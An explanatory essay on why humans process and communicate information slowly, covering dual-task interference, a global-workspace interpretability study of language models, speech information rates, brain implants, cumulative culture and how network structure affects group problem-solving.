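Zheng and Meister offer an evolutionary explanation. Only animals that move have nervous systems, and the earliest nervous systems probably guided animals towards food and away from predators. An animal following a smell through the water is in one place and can move in only one direction at a time. It doesn't need a brain that tracks a thousand paths at once, because only one of those paths starts from where it is.

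Human thought may have inherited this design by becoming a kind of navigation through ideas. Zheng and Meister note that parts of the cerebellum, long known for controlling movement, connect to the prefrontal cortex and take part in thinking. People who compete at memorising long lists also tend to imagine walking through a familiar place and leaving an item at each stop. These observations fit the theory, but they would also fit if spatial memory were useful for other reasons.

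On this view the limit is biological, and software that never had a body to steer could avoid it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy similarly argue that artificial general intelligence would not automatically be subject to human limits, and they list the refractory period among three bottlenecks in human information processing. They suggest building such limits into machines, for instance by adding delays, to keep them from far surpassing people.

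The evolutionary account explains why early animals did not need to do several things at once. It is less clear why people still can't, even though they would gain a great deal from it. Zheng and Meister admit that the account does not explain how the constraint is built into the brain. They also complain that phrases such as "attentional bottleneck" explain nothing until someone identifies the scarce resource. Neurons do not seem to be scarce, since simple decisions need so few of them.

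### Why sharing what you know causes interference

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues proposed that a different kind of scarcity limits multitasking in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures* (2017). They used formal analysis and simulated networks to argue that tasks interfere with each other when they use the same internal representations. Networks come to share representations because sharing makes learning faster.

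A person shown the word GREEN printed in red ink might respond to the ink or to the word, and might answer aloud or by pressing a key, which makes four possible tasks. A neural network could learn each task with its own set of internal units, but it would then have to learn to tell red ink from green ink twice, once for speaking and once for pressing keys.

A network learns faster if it learns one representation of ink colour and connects it to both the voice and the hand. Once it can name colours aloud, it only needs a new connection from that representation to learn to press a key for each colour. The saving grows with the number of tasks. Ten kinds of input and ten kinds of response make a hundred possible pairings, for which the network needs ten shared input representations instead of a hundred separate ones.

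Now suppose the network has to name the ink color aloud while pressing a key for the word. The two tasks interfere even though they use different inputs and outputs, because the shared representations of the ink and the word each feed both the voice and the hand. When both tasks are active, the voice and the hand each receive "red" from the ink and "green" from the word, and nothing in the network's activity indicates which signal belongs to which response.

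Doing the tasks one after the other solves the problem. The network switches on the units for the ink and the voice, gives its answer, and then switches on those for the word and the hand. A network that has learned efficiently may therefore work best serially, even with plenty of spare units. This could explain why a billion prefrontal neurons don't allow a thousand simultaneous thoughts, because more neurons help only if the tasks use different ones.

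The theory can also explain the dispute over practice. People would have a good reason to queue unfamiliar tasks, as Meyer and Kieras supposed, because doing them together would produce errors. Long practice at a particular pair could gradually give each task its own pathway, so queueing would no longer help. Practice would then reduce interference much more for the trained pair than for other pairs.

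Zheng and Meister note that everyday life consists of rapid switching between small jobs (making tea involves about 45), and they speculate that the prefrontal cortex may contain thousands of modules, each for a specific "microtask". If it does, it is unclear why so many specialised modules so rarely work on separate problems at the same time. One possible explanation is that the modules rely on shared representations rather than separate pathways, though nobody has shown that shared representations cause the refractory period in people.

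The trade-off doesn't depend on neurons being living cells, so an artificial network that learns by sharing representations should have the same trade-off. But a computer stores the network's weights separately from the activity they produce, so it can use one set of weights to process two inputs at once without mixing the results. The network can learn the colours once, then name the ink in one run and classify the word in another at the same time. In a brain, the connections and the activity occupy the same tissue, so a person cannot use the same visual system for two separate runs at once. A machine can therefore keep the fast learning that comes from sharing and avoid the interference, as long as it has the hardware to run the tasks separately.

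### Serial writing and parallel runs

A language model has a different serial limit. It can process all the tokens of a prompt at once because they are all available from the start, but it writes its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. At the assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a 2,000-token chain of reasoning takes 20 seconds. With enough hardware, a hundred separate runs of the same model could write 200,000 tokens in the same 20 seconds, but a single chain of that length would take over half an hour.

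A hundred shorter chains of steps can't replace one long chain if each step in the long chain needs the result of the step before it. This limit comes from the problem, so it applies to both people and machines. The psychological refractory period, by contrast, delays the second of two tasks even when neither needs the other's result.

A model also takes serial steps before it writes anything. For each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the previous one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) traced such steps in Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model's internal state represented 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49. If a calculation needs more steps than the stack allows, the model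 has to write out intermediate results and read them back.

### A shared workspace in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues' paper is mainly about whether language models contain something like the *global workspace* that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and out of awareness. A few items at a time enter a shared workspace, where other processes can use them for reasoning and speech. A workspace with limited room would be a natural place for a bottleneck.

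The researchers looked for internal representations that a model could put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change to the model's internal state would make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later, on average across a thousand texts. They call the tool based on this calculation the Jacobian lens. It takes the model's internal state at a given moment and ranks the words which that state makes the model more likely to say.

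They then tested whether the model used these representations to reason. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the representation for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

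A single representation could also serve several purposes, like the shared representations in Musslick and Cohen's theory. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Swaps worked well for countries but poorly for some other categories. Only 76 of the full set of 192 trials gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. The tool probably captures only part of the structure, because it can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

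Other processing did not depend on the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Broadly suppressing the most active workspace contents brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but had almost no effect on classifying sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions. This resembles the difference in people between demanding tasks and well-practised ones such as walking.

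The workspace also has limited room. About 25 word representations were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal state. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any point, and earlier words dropped out as new ones arrived. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, because the six words were spread across many layers and a single layer held only one or two.

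### Two silent tasks at once

Gurnee and colleagues also ran something close to a dual-task experiment. They told the model to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on two other things, and used the lens to see what was in the workspace as it copied. In one version, both things were simple ideas, citrus fruits and farm animals. In the other, the model had to think about a topic such as citrus fruits while working out 3² − 2.

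The two simple ideas barely interfered with each other. At tokens where one was present, the other was present 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that paired results from separate prompts. The idea and the sum interfered more. When one was present, the other was present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The model tended to represent the fruit at some tokens and the answer to the sum at others.

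Adding a second extra task interfered modestly with the sum overall. While the model copied a sentence, the correct answer appeared near the top of the lens's list at some point in the response in 95% of trials when the sum was the only extra task, and in 72% when the model also had to hold an idea in mind. In the second case, the model was in a sense doing three things at once.

This is competition for a shared resource, but it differs from the refractory period. The human experiment measures a delay between a signal and a response. A language model runs through the same stack of layers for every token, so a second task cannot delay it in the same way. Instead, competition leaves a representation missing or displaced. The sum was also a silent task, which the researchers scored by looking inside the model. They did not ask for two separate answers and measure whether the second was worse.

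The model also loses less than a person does when something leaves its workspace, because it can retrieve internal representations it computed at earlier tokens. A person's working memory fades within seconds unless they keep refreshing it. The competition occurs within a single run, so a second run of the same model could do the sum while the first thought about fruit.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole brain architecture in a language model. They found no clearly separate processors competing for entry, and they say it is unclear whether the competition they did observe resembles the sudden, all-or-nothing entry that the theory describes in brains. When they gave the model an artificial blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the mixture in proportion, while layers about a third of the way through settled on one country or the other. This test showed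 a sharp choice between two readings of one input, which is different from a limit on doing two tasks.

Two outside neuroscientists, who helped develop the brain theory that the paper draws on, examined the paper while it was still in progress. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the paper was changing during their exchanges with one of its authors, partly in response to their questions.

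Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems may converge on this kind of workspace because it is useful, whatever they are made of. If so, demanding tasks could compete to some extent in any single mind that reasons flexibly with shared concepts. The evidence so far comes from one company's language models, which learned from text written by people. The models' workspace could resemble ours because it solves a general problem, or partly because the models learned to reproduce human writing.

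## How much passes between two people: speech and brain implants

A person who has worked something out still has to tell others, usually in speech or writing. Zheng and Meister's table of human tasks lists 39 bits per second for speaking and about 13 for listening to English. The rates differ because they were counted in different ways, not because speakers produce three times as much information as listeners hear.

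### Bits per syllable

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) analysed recordings of 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages. The 15 short texts had roughly the same meaning in every language. Each person read a text silently, then aloud at least twice, and the researchers analysed the second or third reading. They removed pauses longer than 150 milliseconds and divided the number of syllables by the remaining time. They counted syllables from dictionary pronunciations, so "probably" counted as three even if the speaker dropped one.

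To find the information in each syllable, they took large collections of written text and measured how hard a syllable is to guess from the one before it in the same word:

ID = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / p(x)]

ID stands for information density, p(x, y) is the probability that syllable *x* occurs with *y* after it, and p(x) is the probability of *x*.

Basque had the lowest information density, at 4.8 bits per syllable, and Vietnamese had the highest, at 8.0. The number of distinct syllables in a language strongly affects its density. According to a news report quoted in Isegoria's *Human speech may have a universal transmission rate* (2019), Japanese has 643 distinct syllables and carries about 5 bits in each, while English has 6,949 and carries just over 7.

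People tend to speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. To convey 39 bits per second, a speaker needs nearly eight syllables a second if each carries five bits, but fewer than five if each carries eight. Across all the recordings, speakers averaged 6.63 syllables and 39.15 bits per second.

Coupé and colleagues suggest that social and mental pressures keep languages near this rate. A dense language spoken fast would be hard to plan and follow, and a sparse one spoken slowly would force speakers to hold longer stretches in memory. But rates still vary fairly widely around 39 bits per second. The standard deviation was 13% of the mean for information rates and 17% for speaking speeds, so languages are only somewhat more alike in information rate than in speed. *A Cross-Language Perspective on Speech Information Rate* (Pellegrino, Coupé and Marsico, 2011), an earlier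 paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague, found the same trade-off between density and speed in seven languages, but concluded that it did not necessarily produce a constant rate.

Trott raises further problems in *Do different languages really convey information at the same rate*. The sample has no languages from the Niger-Congo or Afro-Asiatic families, which include Swahili and Arabic. The pattern may also come from the number of syllables a language has, rather than from how predictable they are. Nobody has shown that 39 bits per second is the best rate, and Thai speakers typically fall well below it without any obvious disadvantage.

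Trott's main objection is that the method measures how predictable the sounds are, not how much they mean. Coupé and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also compared how many syllables each language needed for the same 15 texts. This second measure of density correlated closely with the first (0.91), so languages with more bits per syllable do need fewer syllables to convey a message. The method is therefore a reasonable way to compare languages, but it doesn't measure the amount of meaning in a sentence.

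### Why 39 becomes 13

Listeners use far more context than the previous syllable. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, but few listeners would be surprised to hear it at the end of a sentence about the health benefits of eating fish. Coupé and colleagues' method ignores everything outside the word, so it counts as information much of what a listener could have guessed.

Zheng and Meister instead start from the recommended pace for narrating an instructional talk, 160 words a minute, and count one bit per character, as they did for the typist:

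160/60 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character ≈ 13 bits/s

Bergey and DeDeo's *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) reached almost the same figure from recordings of real conversations. They used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was, given more than half a minute of preceding talk. In nearly 55,000 uninterrupted stretches of twelve words, people conveyed an average of 4.04 bits per word and 13.21 bits per second.

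The two estimates agree so closely partly by luck. Zheng and Meister assume five bits per word at 2.7 words a second, while Bergey and DeDeo's averages imply four bits per word at about 3.3 words a second. Bergey and DeDeo's estimate is too high if people predict conversation better than the language model does, and too low if they predict it worse.

One bit per character is a convention. According to *Information Theory and Language*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii asked 683 people to guess the next character in English texts and estimated about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 when they used only the best guessing. At 1.4 bits, the narrator's rate would be nearly 19 bits per second. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that language models' predictions of web text keep improving slightly even after about 10,000 characters of context.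 The information in a sentence therefore depends on how much of the earlier text the reader can use.

The lower figure is the fair comparison for the typist's ten bits per second, because both leave out what a reader of English could predict.

### Is the mouth or the mind too slow?

If people think much faster than they can move their tongues, a device that bypassed the mouth could speed up communication a great deal. It would help less if finding the words takes most of the time.

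Aceves and Evans (2021), in *Human Languages with Greater Information Density Increase Communication Speed*, provide some evidence against a fixed mental rate. They compared audio recordings of the Bible in 265 languages and found that the recordings were shorter in languages that could encode the same text in fewer bits. If every language conveyed meaning at the same speed, the recordings would all have been about the same length. They also cite the idea of an "articulatory bottleneck", which holds that people can plan and understand speech faster than they can pronounce it.

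Bergey and DeDeo found signs that thinking takes time too. Speakers tend to pause, stretch the previous word or say "um" before a word that is hard to predict. "Uh", "um" and "like" made up 6% of the speech in their recordings, and a word that came just after one of them carried about 1.7 extra bits of information. A speaker who says "um" can move her mouth but does not yet have the next word. Together, these delays explained only about 2% of the variation in how surprising words were.

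Listeners also help set the pace. They said "yeah" or "mhm" about every 23 seconds, usually after the speaker had become more predictable, and the speaker's next words tended to be more informative. This suggests that speech is slow partly because speakers deliberately adjust to what listeners already understand.

Reading gives a rough idea of how much faster people could communicate without speech. Zheng and Meister estimate that people read English at 28 to 45 bits per second, two to three times as fast as they comfortably listen. That gain is useful but tiny compared with the difference in speed between speech and a network cable.

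### How much of a mind's work gets out

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence proposed comparing how much a mind computes with how much it can communicate. He calls the ratio an "embodiment factor", because a mind that can share little of its thinking is more confined to its own body. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, gives these rough figures:

| | Desktop computer | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
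| Computation, operations per second | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| Communication, bits per second | 10⁹ | 100 |
| Ratio | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

The human communication figure rounds up an estimate of 60 bits per second for talking or reading. Using 10 or 39 instead would hardly matter on this scale. The computation figure is much less certain, and Lawrence puts a question mark beside it. It comes from an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which may be far more than the brain itself uses. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator, for example, would take far more computing power than the calculator has.

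The two ratios differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. Communication speed accounts for a factor of only 10⁷, and the other 10⁸ comes from the assumption that a brain computes far more than a desktop machine. A supercomputer with the same network link as the desktop would communicate just as quickly but have a much higher ratio.

A language model that communicates in text also has a high ratio of computation to communication. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 tokens a second, its text carries 400 bits per second. If each token takes 100 billion operations, the model performs 10¹³ operations a second, and the ratio is about 25 billion. These are assumed round numbers, but they show that a machine can compute a lot and express very little of it in words. The low ratio in Lawrence's table applies only if a machine sends its data directly, in a form the receiver can use.

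### A lifetime of learning, spoken aloud

Zheng and Meister estimate an upper bound on what a person could learn through the senses in a lifetime. They imagine someone who takes in ten bits every second, day and night, for 100 years. The total is about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than four gigabytes. At Coupé and colleagues' rate for speech, passing all of this on would take:

3 × 10¹⁰ bits / 39 bits/s ≈ 7.7 × 10⁸ s ≈ 24 years

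That is 24 years of nonstop talking. A ten-gigabit-per-second network link could carry the same number of bits in three seconds.

However, the calculation mixes the two ways of counting. The lifetime total uses a rate of ten bits per second, which for text leaves out most of what a reader could predict, while the rate of 39 bits per second includes much of it. At 13 bits per second instead of 39, the talk would last more than 70 years. If people can absorb only about ten bits per second, the listener limits communication as much as the speaker does, and a faster channel would not help until the listener could learn faster.

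Even 24 years is probably far too long for facts, because two people already share most of what they know. Lawrence retells a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He knows her mother has been seriously ill, so he goes to the kitchen and starts making her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows her mother has died.

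If she had thought he was as likely to do this as not, the sound of the kettle gave her one bit of information. It meant so much because they both knew about the illness, the drink and each other, whereas a stranger would have needed a long explanation. Lawrence thinks people put a great deal of intelligence into communicating this way, predicting what others know so that a small signal will be enough.

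Practical skill is hard to pass on in words. An experienced surgeon can describe how to tie off a blood vessel, and a student can memorise every word and still do it badly. The student needs to learn how much tension the thread will bear and what it feels like when tissue is about to tear, and the surgeon may be unable to put either into words. The student has to practise, which takes time however quickly the instructions arrive.

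A complete copy of a brain's connections would contain the skill along with everything else. Zheng and Meister calculate that describing the strength of every synapse would take at most about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which they consider a vast overestimate. Reading that description aloud at 39 bits per second would take about 400,000 years. Even if someone could send it instantly, a second brain has different neurons with different connections, so the synapse strengths would not match its wiring. Two copies of a model have identical structures, so one can use the other's weights.

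### What brain implants have achieved

An implant might remove the delay caused by the mouth or hands. The most advanced speech implants are for people with paralysis and record from brain areas involved in moving the mouth and voice box. When a user tries to speak, software identifies the intended sounds and assembles them into words.

Casey Harrell, who has the motor neuron disease ALS, has used such an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. According to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*, a study published in June 2026 found that he communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about 6.3 in an earlier study when he typed with a head-controlled device. In a test where he copied given words, the system got 99.2% of them right from a vocabulary of 125,000. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for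 people with paralysis* (2026) reports that he communicated more than 1.9 million words over nearly two years.

Fifty-six words a minute is about 4.7 bits per second, assuming five characters a word and one bit per character. This is a large improvement for Harrell, but roughly a third of the rate of ordinary speech.

Speech implants have recently improved more in accuracy than in speed. Zheng and Meister cite a 2023 system that reached 62 words a minute, slightly faster than Harrell's average, but got about 24% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of the same size. The comparison is approximate because the two studies involved different people and conditions. Another system averaged 78 words a minute, half the pace of conversation.

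Counting words also misses some of what a voice conveys. In a study published in June 2025, Harrell used an implant that turned his brain activity directly into a synthetic voice. He could change its tone, emphasise particular words and sing. This makes conversation more natural, but it does not let him choose words faster.

Other laboratories are trying to read speech that the user only imagines. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the first participant in a trial of an implant made by Paradromics. The implant has more than 400 electrodes and records both attempted and imagined speech. Imagining speech could spare users the effort of trying to move paralysed muscles, but they would still have to find the words and put them in order.

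Implants that control a cursor have come closer to ten bits per second. In 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, reported that its first user had reached 8 bits per second in a game of clicking squares on a grid, and that its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. On a grid of 1,024 squares, each correct click conveys ten bits, so 8 bits per second means four correct clicks every five seconds. The company measured this itself, but the result is well within the normal human range. Ordinary mouse users averaged 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second in the pointing study described earlier, though the tasks differ, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

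### Connecting two brains

Speech implants send words to a computer, and other people still have to listen to those words. A few experiments have sent signals from one brain to another without speech. In *BrainNet* (2019), Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues connected the brains of three people playing a game similar to Tetris. Two "senders" could see whether a falling block needed to turn to fill a gap. The third person, the "receiver", controlled the block but could not see the gap.

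Each sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which light they were watching. A magnetic coil then stimulated the receiver's visual cortex so that the receiver saw a flash of light if the answer was yes and no flash if it wasn't. The receiver considered both answers, then used the same kind of electrodes to choose whether to turn the block. The senders could then see the result and send a correction.

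Five groups of three people made the right choice in about 81% of trials. If turning the block was right half the time, a perfectly reliable answer would carry one bit of information, while an answer that was right 81% of the time would carry about 0.3 bits. Even a perfect answer every ten seconds would convey only 0.1 bits per second. The senders could have conveyed the same information much faster by saying "turn".

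BrainNet also relied on a prearranged signal instead of transferring a thought in its original form. The flash meant "turn" only because the players had agreed on it, as two people might agree on a tap on the shoulder. Bostrom noted that machine minds would need a standard format to share knowledge directly, and human brains have no such format more basic than language. More electrodes and better stimulation might raise the bandwidth, but nobody knows how to translate one person's neural activity into activity that would give another person the same idea.

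### Musk's bandwidth problem

Musk said in 2018 that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. He said Neuralink's purpose was to create a high-bandwidth connection that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. If he is right, people have far more to communicate than they can convey by speaking or typing.

Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and they suggest this makes people feel as if they could do them all at once. But people do only one, and choosing one option from a thousand conveys about ten bits of information. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second however many electrodes the implant had, and they say he could use a telephone instead.

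An implant can increase bandwidth, since more electrodes record more signals, but Zheng and Meister claim that throughput would stay about the same because the person still has to decide what to send. The results so far fit their prediction but are a weak test of it. The users had paralysis, and the early devices may have been the main limit, so we can't infer much from these results about how fast a healthy person could communicate through a perfect implant.

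To refute Zheng and Meister's prediction, someone would have to use an implant to make correct choices at several times the best human rates, perhaps at 100 bits per second or more for several minutes. A result of 20 or 30 bits per second would not be enough, because their table contains figures as high as 50. The messages would also have to be unpredictable, because words that the software can predict from the first few words of a sentence should not count as information from the user's brain.

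Musk's claim would fail if healthy people practiced for months with implants that could accurately carry hundreds of bits per second and still communicated no faster than they speak or type. They would need the practice because people also type slowly at first. A similar test could use an implant that sends information into the brain. If people could not learn new facts from it faster than by reading, the limit would be how quickly brains learn.

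## How groups of people get round slow communication

People can benefit from what others know without learning it themselves. A nurse can give a vaccine without being able to make one, and the engineers who run the vaccine factory rely on glass, steel and software that other people designed. Speech is slow, but people have been talking, teaching and writing for thousands of years, and much of what they worked out is still in use.

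Researchers call this build-up *cumulative culture*. People learn a skill from others, improve it a little and pass on the improved version, until the skill is more than one person could have invented alone. Griffiths sees language and teaching as responses to the limits on human communication. Cumulative culture is the main reason to think those limits matter less than the speed of speech suggests.

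### What a society knows

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich describe a society as a "collective brain". According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, an innovation doesn't require a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't require a particular neuron. Innovation depends on how many people can learn from each other, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much their ideas and skills differ.

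People don't need to understand a tool to improve it. If each generation of bow-makers copies whichever bow shoots furthest, bows can get better even when every maker is wrong about why that bow works best. Most people have only a partial idea of how the things around them work, and they overestimate how much they understand.

A group can also hold knowledge that no single member has in full. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that people in different places or at different times may each hold part of it, and that innovations can follow when someone later combines the parts. According to *Animal and human innovation*, Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that culture also helped to shape the human brain, which they think is so large partly because social life and culture kept reinforcing each other.

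Writing saves teachers a lot of time. An expert who taught 10,000 students one at a time, for ten hours each, would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. If she writes a book instead, all the students can read it at once. But each student still has to spend ten hours reading, so writing does little to help people learn faster.

Specialisation and institutions reduce how much each person has to learn. A nurse can trust the label on a vaccine because a regulator has checked the factory, and the regulator can trust the nurse because a college has examined her, so neither has to learn the other's job.

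Good teaching also depends on what the teacher shows. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* describes an experiment in which people combined resources to make virtual items. People who saw the full list of combinations could easily reproduce an item, but those who saw only part of it had to infer the missing steps, roughly like an apprentice who sees a finished chair but never sees anyone make one.

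### The cost of keeping in touch

A group of *n* people contains this many possible pairs:

n(n − 1) / 2

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair up with *n* − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

If everyone in an office of ten spends five minutes a week catching up with each colleague, it takes each person 45 minutes. In an office of 100 it takes more than eight hours, and in an office of 500 it takes nearly 42 hours, which is more than a normal working week.

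Organisations limit how many pairs of people have to talk to each other directly. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs in contact falls from 4,950 to 495. But a message between ordinary members of two teams has to pass through both leaders, which takes three conversations. If each conversation preserves 90% of the relevant detail, about 73% arrives.

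The formula also applies to machines. A team of AI agents has as many pairs as a human team of the same size, but if each exchange takes less time, the team can keep many more of those pairs in contact.

### The burden of knowledge

Cumulative culture also has a drawback, which is that the more a society knows, the more a newcomer has to learn before adding anything. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, extends Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants by pointing out that one must first climb up their backs.

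Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, expected inventors to respond by studying longer and specialising more narrowly. Narrower specialists would then need to work in larger teams. He tested this on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999.

Patents do not give inventors' ages, so Jones wrote a program to look up names and postcodes on a website of public birth records. It found a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors. Among people who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. Jones measured specialisation by how often people who invented alone switched technical fields between one patent and the next. The rate of switching fell by about 6% per decade.

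The trends in team size held in all 36 technical categories Jones examined. The evidence on age is weaker, because the inventors whose ages he found were not a random sample and the upward trend disappeared among people who received their first patent after 35. Larger teams might also have other causes, such as cheaper communication or a greater willingness to name junior colleagues on a patent.

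Jones also tested this by comparing fields. He estimated how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors were less likely to switch fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, for example, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. But inventors in fields with more prior knowledge did not start later. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories.

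Jones's model explains this surprising result by treating education as a cost:

E = (bD)^ε

Here *D* is the depth of knowledge in a field, *b* is the breadth of what the inventor learns, and ε is a positive number that sets how quickly the cost rises. People would avoid a field that demanded much more study than others for the same expected income, so the cost of education evens out between fields. If one field is twice as deep as another, its inventors learn half the breadth. Education can still lengthen over time in every field, because a growing population enlarges the market for inventions and increases the reward for learning more.

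The invention of the microprocessor shows how narrow an expert's knowledge can be. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

People who start later apparently do not make up for it later in life. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their breakthroughs rose by six years over the twentieth century. Later generations were less productive when young but no more productive after early middle age, so they had fewer productive years.

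The burden of knowledge may help explain why productivity growth in leading economies did not accelerate during the twentieth century, even though the number of researchers rose enormously. Another possible explanation is that people made the easiest discoveries first. Jones's model allows for both, but his patent data cannot show how much each contributed.

If earlier discoveries were the easy ones, machines would also find later discoveries harder. But the need to educate every newcomer from the beginning comes from the way people acquire knowledge. Jones notes that physical goods pass easily from one owner to another, whereas every person is born knowing little and learns at a limited rate. A model's weights resemble physical goods in this respect, because new copies of the model have its knowledge without repeating its training.

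### When less communication works better

Groups can do better when their members share less, so slow communication is not purely a handicap. *Collective minds* describes an experiment that Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported in 2016, in which groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds arranged in three levels of increasing complexity. In some groups, all six worked together throughout. In others, they worked in three pairs, which exchanged members twice. The groups divided into pairs reached higher levels.

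David Lazer and Allan Friedman had found a similar effect in a 2007 simulation, *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. Each agent had a solution to a difficult problem. In each round it copied any better solution it found among its neighbours in the network. If it found none, it tried a small change to its own. Networks that spread information quickly were ahead at first, but slower networks eventually found better solutions.

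The fast networks did worse because their agents became alike. Once everyone had copied the best early solution, they all searched for improvements close to it. On a difficult problem, a mediocre solution can be better than every slight variation of it, so small changes don't help. An agent that had kept working on a less promising idea might have found something better, but in the fast networks the agents had all dropped such ideas to copy the best early solution.

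A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a person working alone finds the better of two approaches 20% of the time. If six people all adopt whichever approach someone finds first, and both are equally quick to find, the group ends up with the better one only 20% of the time. If three pairs each settle on an approach separately and then compare results, the chance that at least one pair has the better approach is:

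1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Six people working separately would have a 74% chance, but they could not build on each other's improvements while they worked. In every case, the group must be able to tell which approach is better when it compares them.

Variety also matters when an invention combines earlier ones. An aeroplane needs both engines and wings, so a group that has worked only on engines can't build one yet.

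The best amount of communication depends on the task. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) varied who was connected to whom in groups of 16 people solving a complex problem. When people's contacts were mostly connected to each other too, the group gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. This suggests that a group might do well to share facts widely but let its members interpret them separately.

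*Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* notes that dense connections can also spread useful innovations sooner and make a group less likely to lose them. In a simulation in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, better-connected groups became more skilled but maintained fewer different skills. The change came suddenly, when members averaged about five connections each.

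Some experiments contradict Lazer and Friedman's result. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported in 2012 that groups of 16 people found better solutions in networks that spread information quickly, even on a problem designed to favour slow ones. Real people do not always copy the best answer, so they may preserve some variety even when they can see everyone's work. The evidence supports the claim that too much sharing can hurt a group, but not a general rule about how much is too much.

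The danger also applies to machines. Lazer and Friedman's agents were software, and they copied each other's solutions perfectly. Bostrom's billion copies that synchronise every hour could lose variety for the same reason, and faster than any human group. Keeping some copies apart could avoid the problem, but it would mean giving up some of the shared knowledge that made synchronising attractive.

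### Do tools remove the limits?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses the history of human progress to argue against expecting machines to far surpass people. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI.

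"AI as Normal Technology" makes this argument under the heading "Human ability is not constrained by biology", but its claim is narrower than the heading. It accepts that human abilities have important limitations, "notably speed", and that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than to play whatever the computer recommends. But it argues that few real tasks are like chess. Where a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can automate the fast part and stay in charge of the whole system.

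Narayanan and Kapoor think people already do some other tasks almost as well as they can be done. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project disputes the idea of a ceiling near human performance. Its forecast *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass people at every important mental task. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group agrees that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, but sees no reason why that limit should be at people's current level. An observer in 1980 might have considered professional pundits the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and then found ways of combining forecasts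 that did better still.

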